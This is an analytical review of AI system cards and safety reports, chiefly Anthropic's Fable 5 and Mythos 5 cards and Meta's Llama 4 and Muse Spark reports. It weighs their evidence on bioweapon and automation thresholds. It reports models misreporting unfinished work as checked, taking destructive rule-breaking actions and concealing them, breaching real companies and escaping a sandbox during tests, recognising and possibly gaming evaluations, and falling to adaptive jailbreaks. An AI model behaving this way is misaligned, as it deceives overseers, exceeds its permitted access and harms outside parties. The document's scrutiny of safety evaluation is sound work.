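The alignment chapter grew most between February and June. It covers whether the model deceives its users, sabotages work, ignores limits or behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers use several kinds of evidence, including simulated conversations, records of real use by staff, and measurements of activity inside the model.

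The section on model welfare grew fastest in proportion. It covers whether the model might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, and includes interviews with the model about its own circumstances. Anthropic found Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, "very psychologically settled", while the model kept asking researchers to check its answers against evidence from its internal states. No other large developer publishes such material at this length, but it has little bearing on whether the release was safe. The welfare section and the general capability scores together take up 90 of the 319 pages.

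The card for Fable 5.1 is roughly 100 pages shorter than the one for Fable 5, yet its conclusions are less favourable to the company. Some of the lost pages were important. The contents list for Fable 5 shows four sections on tests by AISI and fourteen pages on the model's awareness of being tested. The list for Fable 5.1 shows no section under AISI's name and none devoted to test awareness, although some of that material may be under broader headings.

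### One claim, from test to release

Anthropic found it hard to make the Fable 5 card's claim about biological weapons. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different protections. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and sold Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate programs that detect requests in risky fields and pass them to an older model.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare human experts whose absence is the main barrier to inventing a new one. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, as it had with earlier models, but whether the model had reached CB-2 was difficult to judge.

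The strongest sign that Mythos 5 had crossed that line came from a harmless stand-in task. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered strain of rice blast, a fungal disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that these plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

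Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but every pair had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how big the advantage would have been without it. There were also only six pairs, and if all six had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five.

A second test had a better human baseline. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had already asked 57 skilled people to study measurements of RNA sequences, predict how other sequences would perform, and design new ones. Anthropic used two warning thresholds, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score. The average of Mythos 5's eight attempts passed the lower threshold on both prediction and design, and one of its designs beat the best human's. The sequences are unpublished, so the model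 can't have memorised the answers. Anthropic calls the test "necessary but insufficient", which is fair because designing a sequence is an early step towards a weapon.

The evidence on the other side came mostly from experts who had worked with the model. In a trial with a catastrophic biological scenario, five teams of three used it to draw up plans, and experts found a critical gap in every plan. Reviewers complained that the model tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work. It sometimes identified a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. It recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas the reviewers considered new.

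Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 because of its weak ideas and poor strategic judgement. It called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models" and placed the model close to CB-2. Neither weakness has a score or a warning threshold, so readers can't tell how much better the model's ideas would have to be before Anthropic changed its mind. Anthropic also couldn't make the designs in a laboratory to test whether they would work.

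The tests support Anthropic's more limited claim that the model can speed up expert teams and raise their chances of success. They don't settle which side of the threshold the model is on, and an equally careful group could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same results.

Anthropic partly allowed for the possibility that its CB-2 verdict was wrong. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers that block frontier biology research, and set up a separate programme for vetted scientists who need that access. The verdict therefore matters less for ordinary customers, who don't get the abilities in dispute. But the classifiers don't protect against someone stealing the model. Anthropic believed that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of obtaining the unprotected biological capabilities, for example by theft, though it didn't think such states were making this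 a priority. It kept its existing level of security and left a fuller discussion of the remaining risk to a later report.

### Where the staff's opinion carries the claim

Anthropic also has to show that its models can't yet automate AI research, and for this it relies much more on its own employees. The concern is that a company whose models do the research could improve them faster than anyone can keep them safe. Until early 2026, the RSP's threshold for this was a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic".

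Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores at which Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule this out. Anthropic therefore turned to a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could do the job with current or near-future tools. Even if 17 per cent of staff had thought it could, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty, by the same calculation used earlier for failed hacking attempts.

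The more serious weakness is that even unanimous employees can be wrong, and these employees worked for a company that wanted to release the model. Some also thought Opus 4.6 would cross the threshold with powerful enough supporting software. Experimental software of this kind had already more than doubled the model's score on one automated test. So the verdict depended partly on how hard Anthropic had tried to draw out the model's abilities.

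Anthropic recognised the problem and found a sensible way to reduce it. When it released Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for each more capable frontier model, to the standard the RSP would require if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic argued in the report for Opus 4.6 that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions was "very low but not negligible". This made the survey less important, because Anthropic had met one of the main requirements anyway. However, the report came out on 10 February, after the launch.

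By the time of Fable 5, the threshold had changed. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Mythos 5 exceeded the highest human-based thresholds on all but one of the company's automated research tests, so Anthropic stopped relying on them. The biggest factor in deciding whether the model crossed the threshold was that employees had used it extensively and didn't find it close to replacing them.

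Anthropic supported this with examples from 886 everyday uses by staff, which is better evidence than a survey. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case it monitored a software release and declared it healthy after checking for only one kind of error. Its later investigation undercounted the errors by a factor of 20.

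Readers can judge these failures, but there is no figure for how often human engineers make the same mistakes. Anthropic used Claude to pick out the problems, and one of the two search instructions was to look for problems that seemed fixable. If the faults are fixable, they offer little assurance about the next model, but they do support the narrower claim that Mythos 5 still needed a competent person watching it in June.

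Anthropic's case against a dramatic acceleration relies partly on an index that combines many test scores. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on it, and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9. Both models were above the earlier trend by a similar amount. Anthropic reasons that if AI were speeding up its own development, the later model would have been further above the trend. The argument makes sense, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap heavily, and one additional model is very little evidence about a trend.

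Anthropic also has internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work. It wrote that these fall well short of a sustained doubling of progress, but that it couldn't be fully open about them "for competitive reasons". It has published some in a separate article, but readers still have to trust the company on one of the few direct measurements of the acceleration it is trying to rule out.

As an outside check, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model sometimes succeeded on tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged from the available evidence that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. Anthropic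 printed that qualification in full on page 51, but in the summary at the front it wrote only that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion.

### Findings that count against the company

Many of the admissions in Anthropic's cards concern the company's own mistakes. During the training of Mythos 5, technical errors exposed some of the model's chain of thought to the process that rewards or penalises the model. That can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. Anthropic reported that the errors affected a small fraction of training episodes and that it had made the same kind of mistake with earlier models.

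Anthropic also found a fault that had affected every past run of one of its tests of AI research ability. The test measures how much a model can speed up the training of a smaller one, and the results had depended on which processor each run happened to use. Anthropic repeated the test on fixed hardware and published the old and new figures side by side. Opus 4.7's score rose by 46 per cent and Mythos Preview's by 43 per cent. Anthropic also discovered that the original card for Sonnet 4.6 had contained the wrong number. None of these corrections changed a release decision, but they show that even detailed figures in a system card can be substantially wrong.

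Some admissions concern tests that no longer work. Opus 4.6 scored about 100 per cent on one set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use its existing cyber benchmarks to track progress. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of that card on LessWrong, pointed out that the RSP also had no formal threshold for cyber risk at any level, and treated this as a failure of the evaluation system itself.

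Anthropic handled a saturated test more questionably in the Fable 5.1 card. A version of the model without its usual training to refuse harmful requests took part in a simulated political influence campaign and scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds on harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons to doubt the result, but both were known before the model took the test. A threshold is of little use if a developer with no better test ready sets the result aside when a model reaches it.

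**Awareness of being tested.** A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test and repeated some of their alignment tests. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic wrote that the model might take part in misuse more often in realistic conditions than its tests suggested, although recognising a possible test might just be part of how the model spots a suspicious request.

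Mythos 5 mentioned being tested or graded more often than earlier models did, and sometimes showed signs of being aware of it without mentioning it. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have undermined its overall conclusions, for two reasons. It had not seen frequent worrying behaviour, or new kinds of it, when staff used the model. It had also run tests in real Anthropic codebases, which the model seemed to find hard to tell from ordinary work.

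The reports of bad behaviour are also specific. A LessWrong post, *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, highlighted Anthropic's description of rare cases in which the model took reckless, excessive measures to complete a difficult task. In rare cases, earlier versions also seemed to hide that they had done this. Mythos 5 still sometimes took destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and measurements of its internal activity suggested that it knew these actions broke the rules. In one case, parallel copies of the model working on mathematics problems used aggressive tactics against one another over shared resources.

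### Time pressure and a process "breaking down"

The clearest sign of haste is the Opus 4.6 card's account of how Anthropic ran the tests. Staff used the model extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic pointed out that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the tests meant to measure it. It didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it had found no sign of dangerous hidden goals. But it warned that, with development schedules still compressed, teams might accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

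Anthropic's reassurance that the model had no dangerous goals is partly circular, because the evidence came from evaluations and the concern is that the model had helped to run evaluations. Anthropic also argues that its normal training methods are unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals, and that argument isn't circular. Anthropic was candid to raise the issue, since outsiders could not have discovered it.

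Outside testers were also short of time. AISI had an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days, according to a passage from the card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* on thezvi. He thought that was only long enough for limited automated tests. For Fable 5, METR made a quick estimate using what it called a minimal set of tasks.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6 under the protections Anthropic had chosen, but argued that the process behind it "is breaking down" and was not on track to give the right answer reliably by the time of Opus 5. He had several reasons besides AISI's three days. Anthropic hadn't managed to draw out the model's full ability on a test of strategic sabotage, which weakened its confidence in the result. It had also checked for deliberate underperformance by having another Claude model grade 1,000 randomly chosen test transcripts, and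 it acknowledged that this could miss subtle cases.

Anthropic's own statements support him. For both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the company wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". But a process can become less certain without breaking down. After Opus 4.6, Anthropic added the 886 reviewed uses and the comparison with 57 people, and it put extra safeguards on Fable 5 when it was unsure. Mowshowitz was less harsh about the next model. In thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, he thought it would be very hard for a model to hide a severe problem from so many different tests, but that some relatively simple strategies could get a misaligned model through all of them.

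Anthropic published five system cards in 97 days: Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, Fable 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. In thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz remarked that he faced yet another card, this one 244 pages long, and that updates were coming more rapidly. Few outsiders can read a card of that length closely before the next one is published.

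Some of the pressure to release Fable 5 quickly affected its usefulness instead of its safety. Anthropic wrote that it had concentrated on making the classifiers hard to get around "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and would work on their precision later, which meant accepting that they would block some harmless requests. If a company has to cut something to meet a launch date, cutting precision is much better than cutting tests.

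One of those safeguards also changed within two days. Fable 5 was to be less effective at helping people build competing frontier models, and a reader in a Hacker News discussion of the *System Card* quoted the original version as saying that this restriction would "not be visible to the user". Customers could object to the hidden restriction only because Anthropic had described it. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced it with one that visibly passes the request to another model, and had recorded the change at the front of the card.

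### Whether the alarm is advertising

Critics say a company would publish frightening findings about its own product because they make it sound powerful. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) called Anthropic's publicity for Mythos "heavy on the spin" and possibly "deliberately fearmongering for attention". Ars Technica was also wary, writing that the model was "supposedly" too good at finding security flaws to release.

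The objection has some force, since a business customer who reads that a model can find unknown flaws in every major browser may well want to buy it. Mowshowitz replies that a false claim would quickly have backfired. Anthropic had demonstrated numerous real flaws in public, and some of the world's largest technology and security companies had agreed to work with it and could see for themselves whether the model was any good. Tom's Hardware itself credited the effort with helping Mozilla fix hundreds of vulnerabilities, but noted that other models might have done the same.

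So the claim about hacking seems largely true, and it is also good advertising. Findings that make the product less attractive are a better test of candour. The card reports that Anthropic made an error in training Fable 5, that the model gave worse answers than before in some conversations about suicide, and that it told users it had tested code when it hadn't. It often describes these findings in more detail than alarming ones like the hacking claim.

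Other critics think Anthropic's cards are too comforting. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, wrote that the company could truthfully claim only "new high scores on our alignment benchmarks", because a very capable model is good at giving examiners what they want. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, argued that Anthropic had trained away visible warning signs without understanding their cause.

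Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who worked on the card, replied that it made fairly clear that the company's methods wouldn't be adequate for a superintelligent system. But he wasn't fully happy with the result. His early drafts had been blunter, and with more time he would have pushed for somewhat different language. This is one of the few first-hand accounts of how editing and the schedule affect the wording of a system card.

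The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Anthropic measures behaviour, and its claim was probably accurate in that sense. Yudkowsky and Soares care about what drives the behaviour, which none of Anthropic's tests can yet establish. They would have had much less to object to if the summary had reported the lowest measured rate of misbehaviour, which would have been just as informative.

### Risk reports and the policy of February 2026

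When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, it moved part of the safety argument from the system card to periodic risk reports, which also describe the safeguards in depth. A system card now explains how a new model changes the latest assessment. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis for any model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

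The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument as numbered claims, starting with what experience of earlier models would lead one to expect and then turning to the alignment tests. A critic can reject one claim and see what depends on it, which is much harder to do with a long list of test results. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) did something similar for Mythos Preview in April. Three days after publishing it, Anthropic clarified that its staff had attacked only one key part of its monitoring system to look for weaknesses. Readers could easily miss that kind of detail in a 244-page card.

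The arrangement also saves repetition, but it has made the evidence harder to follow. To understand why Anthropic thinks Fable 5 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a reader needs the Fable 5 card, the April update for Mythos Preview and the February report. A bigger problem is that Anthropic used the Fable 5 card to defer discussion of the remaining risk from new biological weapons and the long-term implications of test awareness to a forthcoming risk report. A risk report followed in August, about two months after the launch. Anthropic was least certain about these two subjects, so a customer or regulator would have wanted the analysis in June.

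The new policy also dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under the old promise, an outsider who showed from a system card that a model had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards would also have shown that Anthropic had to stop. Now Anthropic could accept that finding and still have grounds to continue if it lacked such a lead.

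### The incidents that the cards missed

The new arrangement had its first serious test that summer. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The tests should have had no connection to outside systems, but a misconfigured environment let the models reach the internet. According to Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype, and each behaved differently once there were signs that its targets were real.

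The earliest intrusions happened in April. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that Anthropic found them only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July, and that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) describes a large-scale review that looked specifically for signs that models had reached the internet.

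In the meantime, Anthropic had published four system cards, and the incidents affected the conclusions of all of them. The first, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, rated the risk from misaligned behaviour "very low". The card for Fable 5 gave the same rating in June, though its summary said "low" until Anthropic corrected it on 25 June to match the main text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 repeated the "very low" rating five days later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relied on the Fable 5 assessment because the new model was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying behaviour.

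Anthropic discovered the incidents in late July, so it could not have reported them in May or June. The Opus 5 card is harder to judge. It came out three days after OpenAI's disclosure and six days before Anthropic's own, and it is unclear from the dates whether Anthropic had found any of the incidents by then. If its review had already begun, saying so in the card would have been useful.

It is more troubling that nobody noticed the incidents earlier. They took place in Anthropic's own evaluations, which supply the evidence for its system cards, and the company had the transcripts. But the review covered 141,006 runs. If each incident is counted as a single run, about one run in 47,000 contained one, and a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, like the one Anthropic used to look for underperformance in Opus 4.6, would have had only a 2 per cent chance of including any. Another hundred pages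 on the usual tests wouldn't have helped, because someone had to search all the runs for this particular problem. Anthropic did so only after bad news from a competitor prompted the search.

The incidents also exposed a weakness in basing one assessment on another. Opus 5's rating depended on Fable 5's, which depended on Mythos Preview's. This saves a lot of work as long as the original assessment is sound, but when Anthropic learned something that weakened that assessment, every later rating became less secure too.

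In both the August risk report and the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after the incidents. It isn't clear whether it also added a note to the four earlier cards. Many of its cards already open with a list of corrections, some as small as a mistaken decimal or a broken link, so a note about the revised rating could go there.

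The Fable 5.1 card also has a section on a new incident. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its isolated environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and reported it "for transparency". This time, customers could read about the incident on the day the model came out.

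## Meta: from a brief Llama 4 card to a long report on Muse Spark

In April 2025 Meta published no dangerous-capability scores for its flagship model, but a year later it published a 160-page safety report for the next one. Between the two releases, it stopped letting the public download its best model.

### What Meta published with Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 as open-weight models. One model card, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, covers both. It estimates that training them caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions and reports their scores in mathematics, coding and reading charts, but it gives no scores from safety tests.

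Meta named three areas of "critical risk" in the card: chemical, biological and similar weapons, child safety, and cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, it identified the abilities an attacker would need from a model, tested Llama 4 and rival models for them, and concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable a catastrophe. For chemical and biological weapons, it said it had used expert-designed tests of whether the model could meaningfully help an attacker, but gave no conclusion. Meta already had a safety framework that defined moderate, high and critical levels of risk, so it could have stated in one sentence which level Llama 4 had reached.

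Meta also wrote that it had put great emphasis on stopping Llama 4 from refusing harmless requests. It gave no refusal rates, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had become more willing to answer harmful requests too.

In the card, Meta leaves much of the safety work to the developers who build on the model, advising them to add Meta's filtering tools and test their own applications. This advice suits a company making a customer-service chatbot, but an attacker can download the model and leave the filters off. So test results for the model without filters matter more for an open-weight release than for a closed one.

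Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Llama 4's scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Meta earned a point for naming the risks it had considered, but none for reporting the results of its risk tests, disclosing which outsiders had tested the model before release, or showing how much its safety training had reduced the risks. Meta's total score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that, of the six companies the Index has scored every year, Meta came first in 2023 and last in 2025. It also notes that Meta had released no technical report for Llama 4.

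The zeros on risk are harder to excuse than some of the other missing points, which reflect strict marking. For example, Meta disclosed that pre-training had taken 7.38 million hours of processor time but got no credit because the Index required the number of calculations.

Meta published some risk scores for Llama 4 a year after making the model available to download, when it used Maverick as a comparison model in the Muse Spark report. Maverick scored 26.1 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, slightly above the 22 per cent that OpenAI gives as the average for human experts. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, it scored 85.9 per cent, against about 60 per cent for experts who answered some of the questions. But it scored zero on three of five tasks that required biological design software. The multiple-choice test dates from 2024, so Meta could have run it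 before releasing Llama 4.

### The Muse Spark report

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and announced a new safety framework the same day. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced "Safety & Preparedness Reports", which would contain Meta's test results, its reasons for deploying a model and the limitations it was still working on. The first, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April, twenty days after the launch. That date alone doesn't prove the report was late, because Meta had already referred readers to it on launch day and an earlier version may have existed.

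The launch-day post on safety was much less informative. In it, Meta claimed "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured" but gave no scores. The post also didn't mention that the model was probably "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before Meta added safeguards.

Under the new framework, a model is high risk if it could substantially contribute to one of several defined routes to a catastrophe. Meta can deploy such a model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of control. These three subjects take up 56 pages of the report, and the rest is mostly about resistance to attack and the model's general behaviour.

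**Chemical and biological weapons.** Muse Spark scored 49.7 per cent on the virology test, about the same as GPT-5.4. That test doesn't measure whether the model would help someone make a weapon, so Meta worked with the AI company Faculty on 44 tasks that cover the steps where an attacker is likely to get stuck. An answer counted as "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points on an expert's marking scheme. Muse Spark met that threshold on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks, and 12 of 13 tasks in areas such as planning and avoiding detection.

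These results could be too low because the model had no internet access or other tools. They could also be too high because a plan with a fatal flaw could still count as enabling. Meta left such "critical failures" out of the scores because experts couldn't agree on which mistakes would ruin a plan. Meta used one of the open-weight models in the comparison to grade every answer, including that model's own. This model, which Meta didn't name, did about as well as Muse Spark. If its scores are right, an attacker could already get similar help from a model that nobody can withdraw. Meta still classed Muse Spark as high risk and added safeguards.

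The evidence for the safeguards is weaker than the evidence for the danger. Meta's chatbot refused 98 per cent of 501 dangerous biology prompts, and Meta called its refusals state of the art. But Meta compared its finished product, with all its protections, to rival models accessed through their developers' programming interfaces (APIs), without any extra protections that the rivals' own apps may have. It also tested these refusals only with fixed attacks, such as hiding a request in a poem. In a separate test on a wider range of forbidden requests, an attacker that adapted to the model's answers succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 37.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. That test left out the chatbot's additional protections, so the product may do better. Meta keeps some of those protections secret, and outsiders can't check whether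 they make up the difference.

**Cyberattacks.** The cybersecurity chapter is more convincing because Meta checked whether its test set-up was lowering the model's score. Muse Spark found 43.5 per cent of the flaws in a test based on real software, well below the 66.6 per cent that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta then ran Claude in the same set-up, where it scored 72.2 per cent, so a poor set-up is unlikely to explain the gap.

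Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra, ran Muse Spark 20 times on each of ten simulated attack scenarios that required moving through several connected computers. The model never completed any of them. With only 20 attempts at each, its true success rate on any one scenario could still be as high as about 14 per cent, but 200 failures in total are good evidence that it was poor at this kind of attack. Meta rated the cyber risk moderate.

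**Loss of control.** Meta reported some unfavourable results here. In a test of models with access to tools, Muse Spark acted harmfully in pursuit of its goals 47.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta argued that the result wasn't yet relevant to its chatbot, which lacked that kind of independence. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness, or recognising that it is being tested, that it had observed in any model. In Meta's own tests, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8 per cent of samples from public tests and 2 per cent from internal ones.

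Meta then found signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which had affected the launch decision. It acknowledged that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make the whole assessment look credible, and that behavioural tests can't rule this out. Meta also used PropensityBench, a test designed outside the company that puts a model under simulated operational pressure. UMIACS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) attributes it to a collaboration led by the University of Maryland.

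The report contains some errors. Meta gives the share of biological tasks on which Muse Spark was at least possibly enabling as 53 per cent in one place and 50 per cent in another, and only the second figure matches 8 out of 16. Meta also claims that the model matched or beat its peers on all but one of the five design tasks, although the report's chart shows it trailing GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 on a second task. Neither error affects the conclusion, and readers can catch them only because Meta published the underlying numbers.

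Meta names its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk as the key people who decided which risk threshold the model had reached. That is more than Google or OpenAI disclosed about their recent flagships, but it also shows that the executive in charge of Meta's AI effort helped decide whether his own product was safe enough.

### The two documents side by side

| Subject | Llama 4 card, April 2025 | Muse Spark report, April 2026 |
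|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tests mentioned; no scores or conclusion | Scores on knowledge, design tasks and 44 attack-related tasks; high risk before safeguards, moderate or lower after |
| Cyberattacks | Tests described; no scores; catastrophic risk judged implausible | 43.5 per cent on real software flaws; no success in ten simulated attacks; moderate risk |
| Child safety | Methods described; no scores | Part of content safety, for which Meta gives no quantitative results |
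| Loss of control | Not among the critical risks | 22 pages; moderate or lower risk |
| Refusing harmless requests | Described as reduced; no rates | 8 per cent on one general test, 11 per cent for cybersecurity questions |
| Outside evaluators | None named | Several, including Apollo and Irregular |

The row on child safety is the exception because it has no figures. The omission is strange, since Meta had called child safety a critical risk in 2025 and billions of people use its apps. Meta wrote that it had set internal limits for content safety and made sure its chatbot met them, but it published neither the limits nor the results.

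### Why Meta's reporting changed

Meta's explanation is that Muse Spark was more capable. In its launch announcement, Meta wrote that it had tested the model extensively because of its broad reasoning abilities in scientific fields that can be used for good or harm. The scores partly support this. Muse Spark scored nearly twice as high as Maverick on virology, but only 2.5 points higher on the multiple-choice biology test. Greater danger is a good reason to test more, but it doesn't explain why Meta published no results for the weaker model, even though they might have been reassuring.

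Muse Spark also came from a different team. It was the first release from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which was less than a year old, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama. Weiss's *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (2026) described Meta as accelerating its AI work under Alexandr Wang. The report lists the new lab's preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team among its authors. So a new group wrote the report, but there is no direct evidence that Wang or anyone else chose to disclose more than the Llama team had.

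The move to a closed model made the safety argument easier. Meta assumed that an attacker wouldn't have the model's weights, so it didn't test what someone could do by fine-tuning Muse Spark for harm. It could also rely on refusals and monitoring that it controls. For an open-weight model, it would have had to show that the risk was acceptable without those safeguards. This is clear from the report, but whether the easier argument made Meta more willing to publish is conjecture.

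Competition may have encouraged fuller disclosure here. *Life After Llama* argues that Meta was positioning itself to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. All three already published safety reports of some kind, and Meta's scorecard compares Muse Spark with a model from each. A customer choosing between the four companies would probably expect similar documentation from all of them. Again, there is no evidence that Meta considered this.

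A wish to comply with California's SB 53 would be a poor explanation for the 44 pages in the Muse Spark report on the model's personality, values and other behaviour. The law, which requires a transparency report for a new frontier model, took effect between the two releases, and Meta's legal and compliance teams took part in the review before launch. But Meta didn't mention the law when it introduced the new reports.

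The most speculative explanation is that Meta was responding to criticism. Stanford published Meta's low score in December 2025, four months before the launch, and the new report supplies much of what the Index had marked as missing, including risk scores and named outside evaluators. But Meta could just as easily have copied those features from its rivals' cards.

### What followed the first report

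Meta kept up this level of detail for at least one more major release. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is about 111 pages long and is dated 9 July, the day the model came out. Meta also wrote the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* for a version that uses several agents to reason for longer, and concluded that this version's risk levels were the same as Muse Spark's. OpenAI's critics had asked for this kind of coverage of GPT-5.4 Pro.

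Muse Spark 1.1 was much better at hacking than the first version. It solved 92.9 per cent of the challenges in Cybench, a public test, at the first attempt, up from 65.4 per cent. Meta could no longer rule out high cyber risk before safeguards. Meta was also offering the model to outside developers through an API, with tools that let it act more independently. In the earlier test of harmful actions, the rate fell from 47.7 per cent to 1.1 per cent, which matters more for a model with these tools than it did for the original chatbot.

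For chemical and biological risks, Meta reran the general science tests and kept the high rating, but referred readers to the first report for the 44 attack-related tasks. Reusing an alarming result is reasonable because it keeps the stricter safeguards in place. A gap in the discussion of biological weapons with new properties is harder to excuse. In April, Meta put off a full assessment of that danger until a later deployment required one, and noted that design skills matter most when people can connect a model to other software, for example through an API. In July it released the API, but its summary of the results applies the high rating only to the less advanced weapons threats.

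The two reports are also hard to compare because Meta probably changed the test or the scoring between them. The adaptive attacker's success rate against the first Muse Spark was 44.6 per cent in the first report and 25.2 per cent in the second, and its rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7 to 51 per cent. Its rate against the new model was 0.5 per cent, which is a large improvement even on 25.2 per cent.

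In August, AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* recorded a failure similar to those Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. During a cybersecurity test that Meta ran with Irregular, a set-up mistake reportedly gave a Meta model, which the database lists as Muse Spark 1.1, access to the internet, and the model exploited a flaw in a real company's service. Meta had promised in its first report to disclose relevant incidents from the pre-release deployment of future models. It is unclear whether that promise covers an accident during a test of a model already on sale, but customers would want to know about it either way.

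Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, a page for developers, also lists Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Glimmer, which shows how quickly the range has grown. Glimmer is an open-weight model, so the argument Meta made for Muse Spark doesn't apply to it. Anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals and run it without Meta's monitoring. A safety report on Glimmer as deep as the one on Muse Spark would have to include the fine-tuning tests that Meta left out for Muse Spark, or show that Glimmer isn't capable enough to need them.

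In September 2026, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had cited the company's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. A delay is better evidence of caution than a promise, because the company gives something up by delaying. But outsiders would need to know what Meta found, and what it changed before going ahead, to judge whether companies can be left to slow down on their own.

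## xAI and the open-weight developers: strong models with little safety documentation

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. The day before, the company's chatbot had started posting antisemitic ideas and calling itself "MechaHitler". Musk blamed a system that was "too eager to please" and said it would be fixed. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) noted, however, that xAI's team never mentioned the episode in the hour-long launch demonstration.

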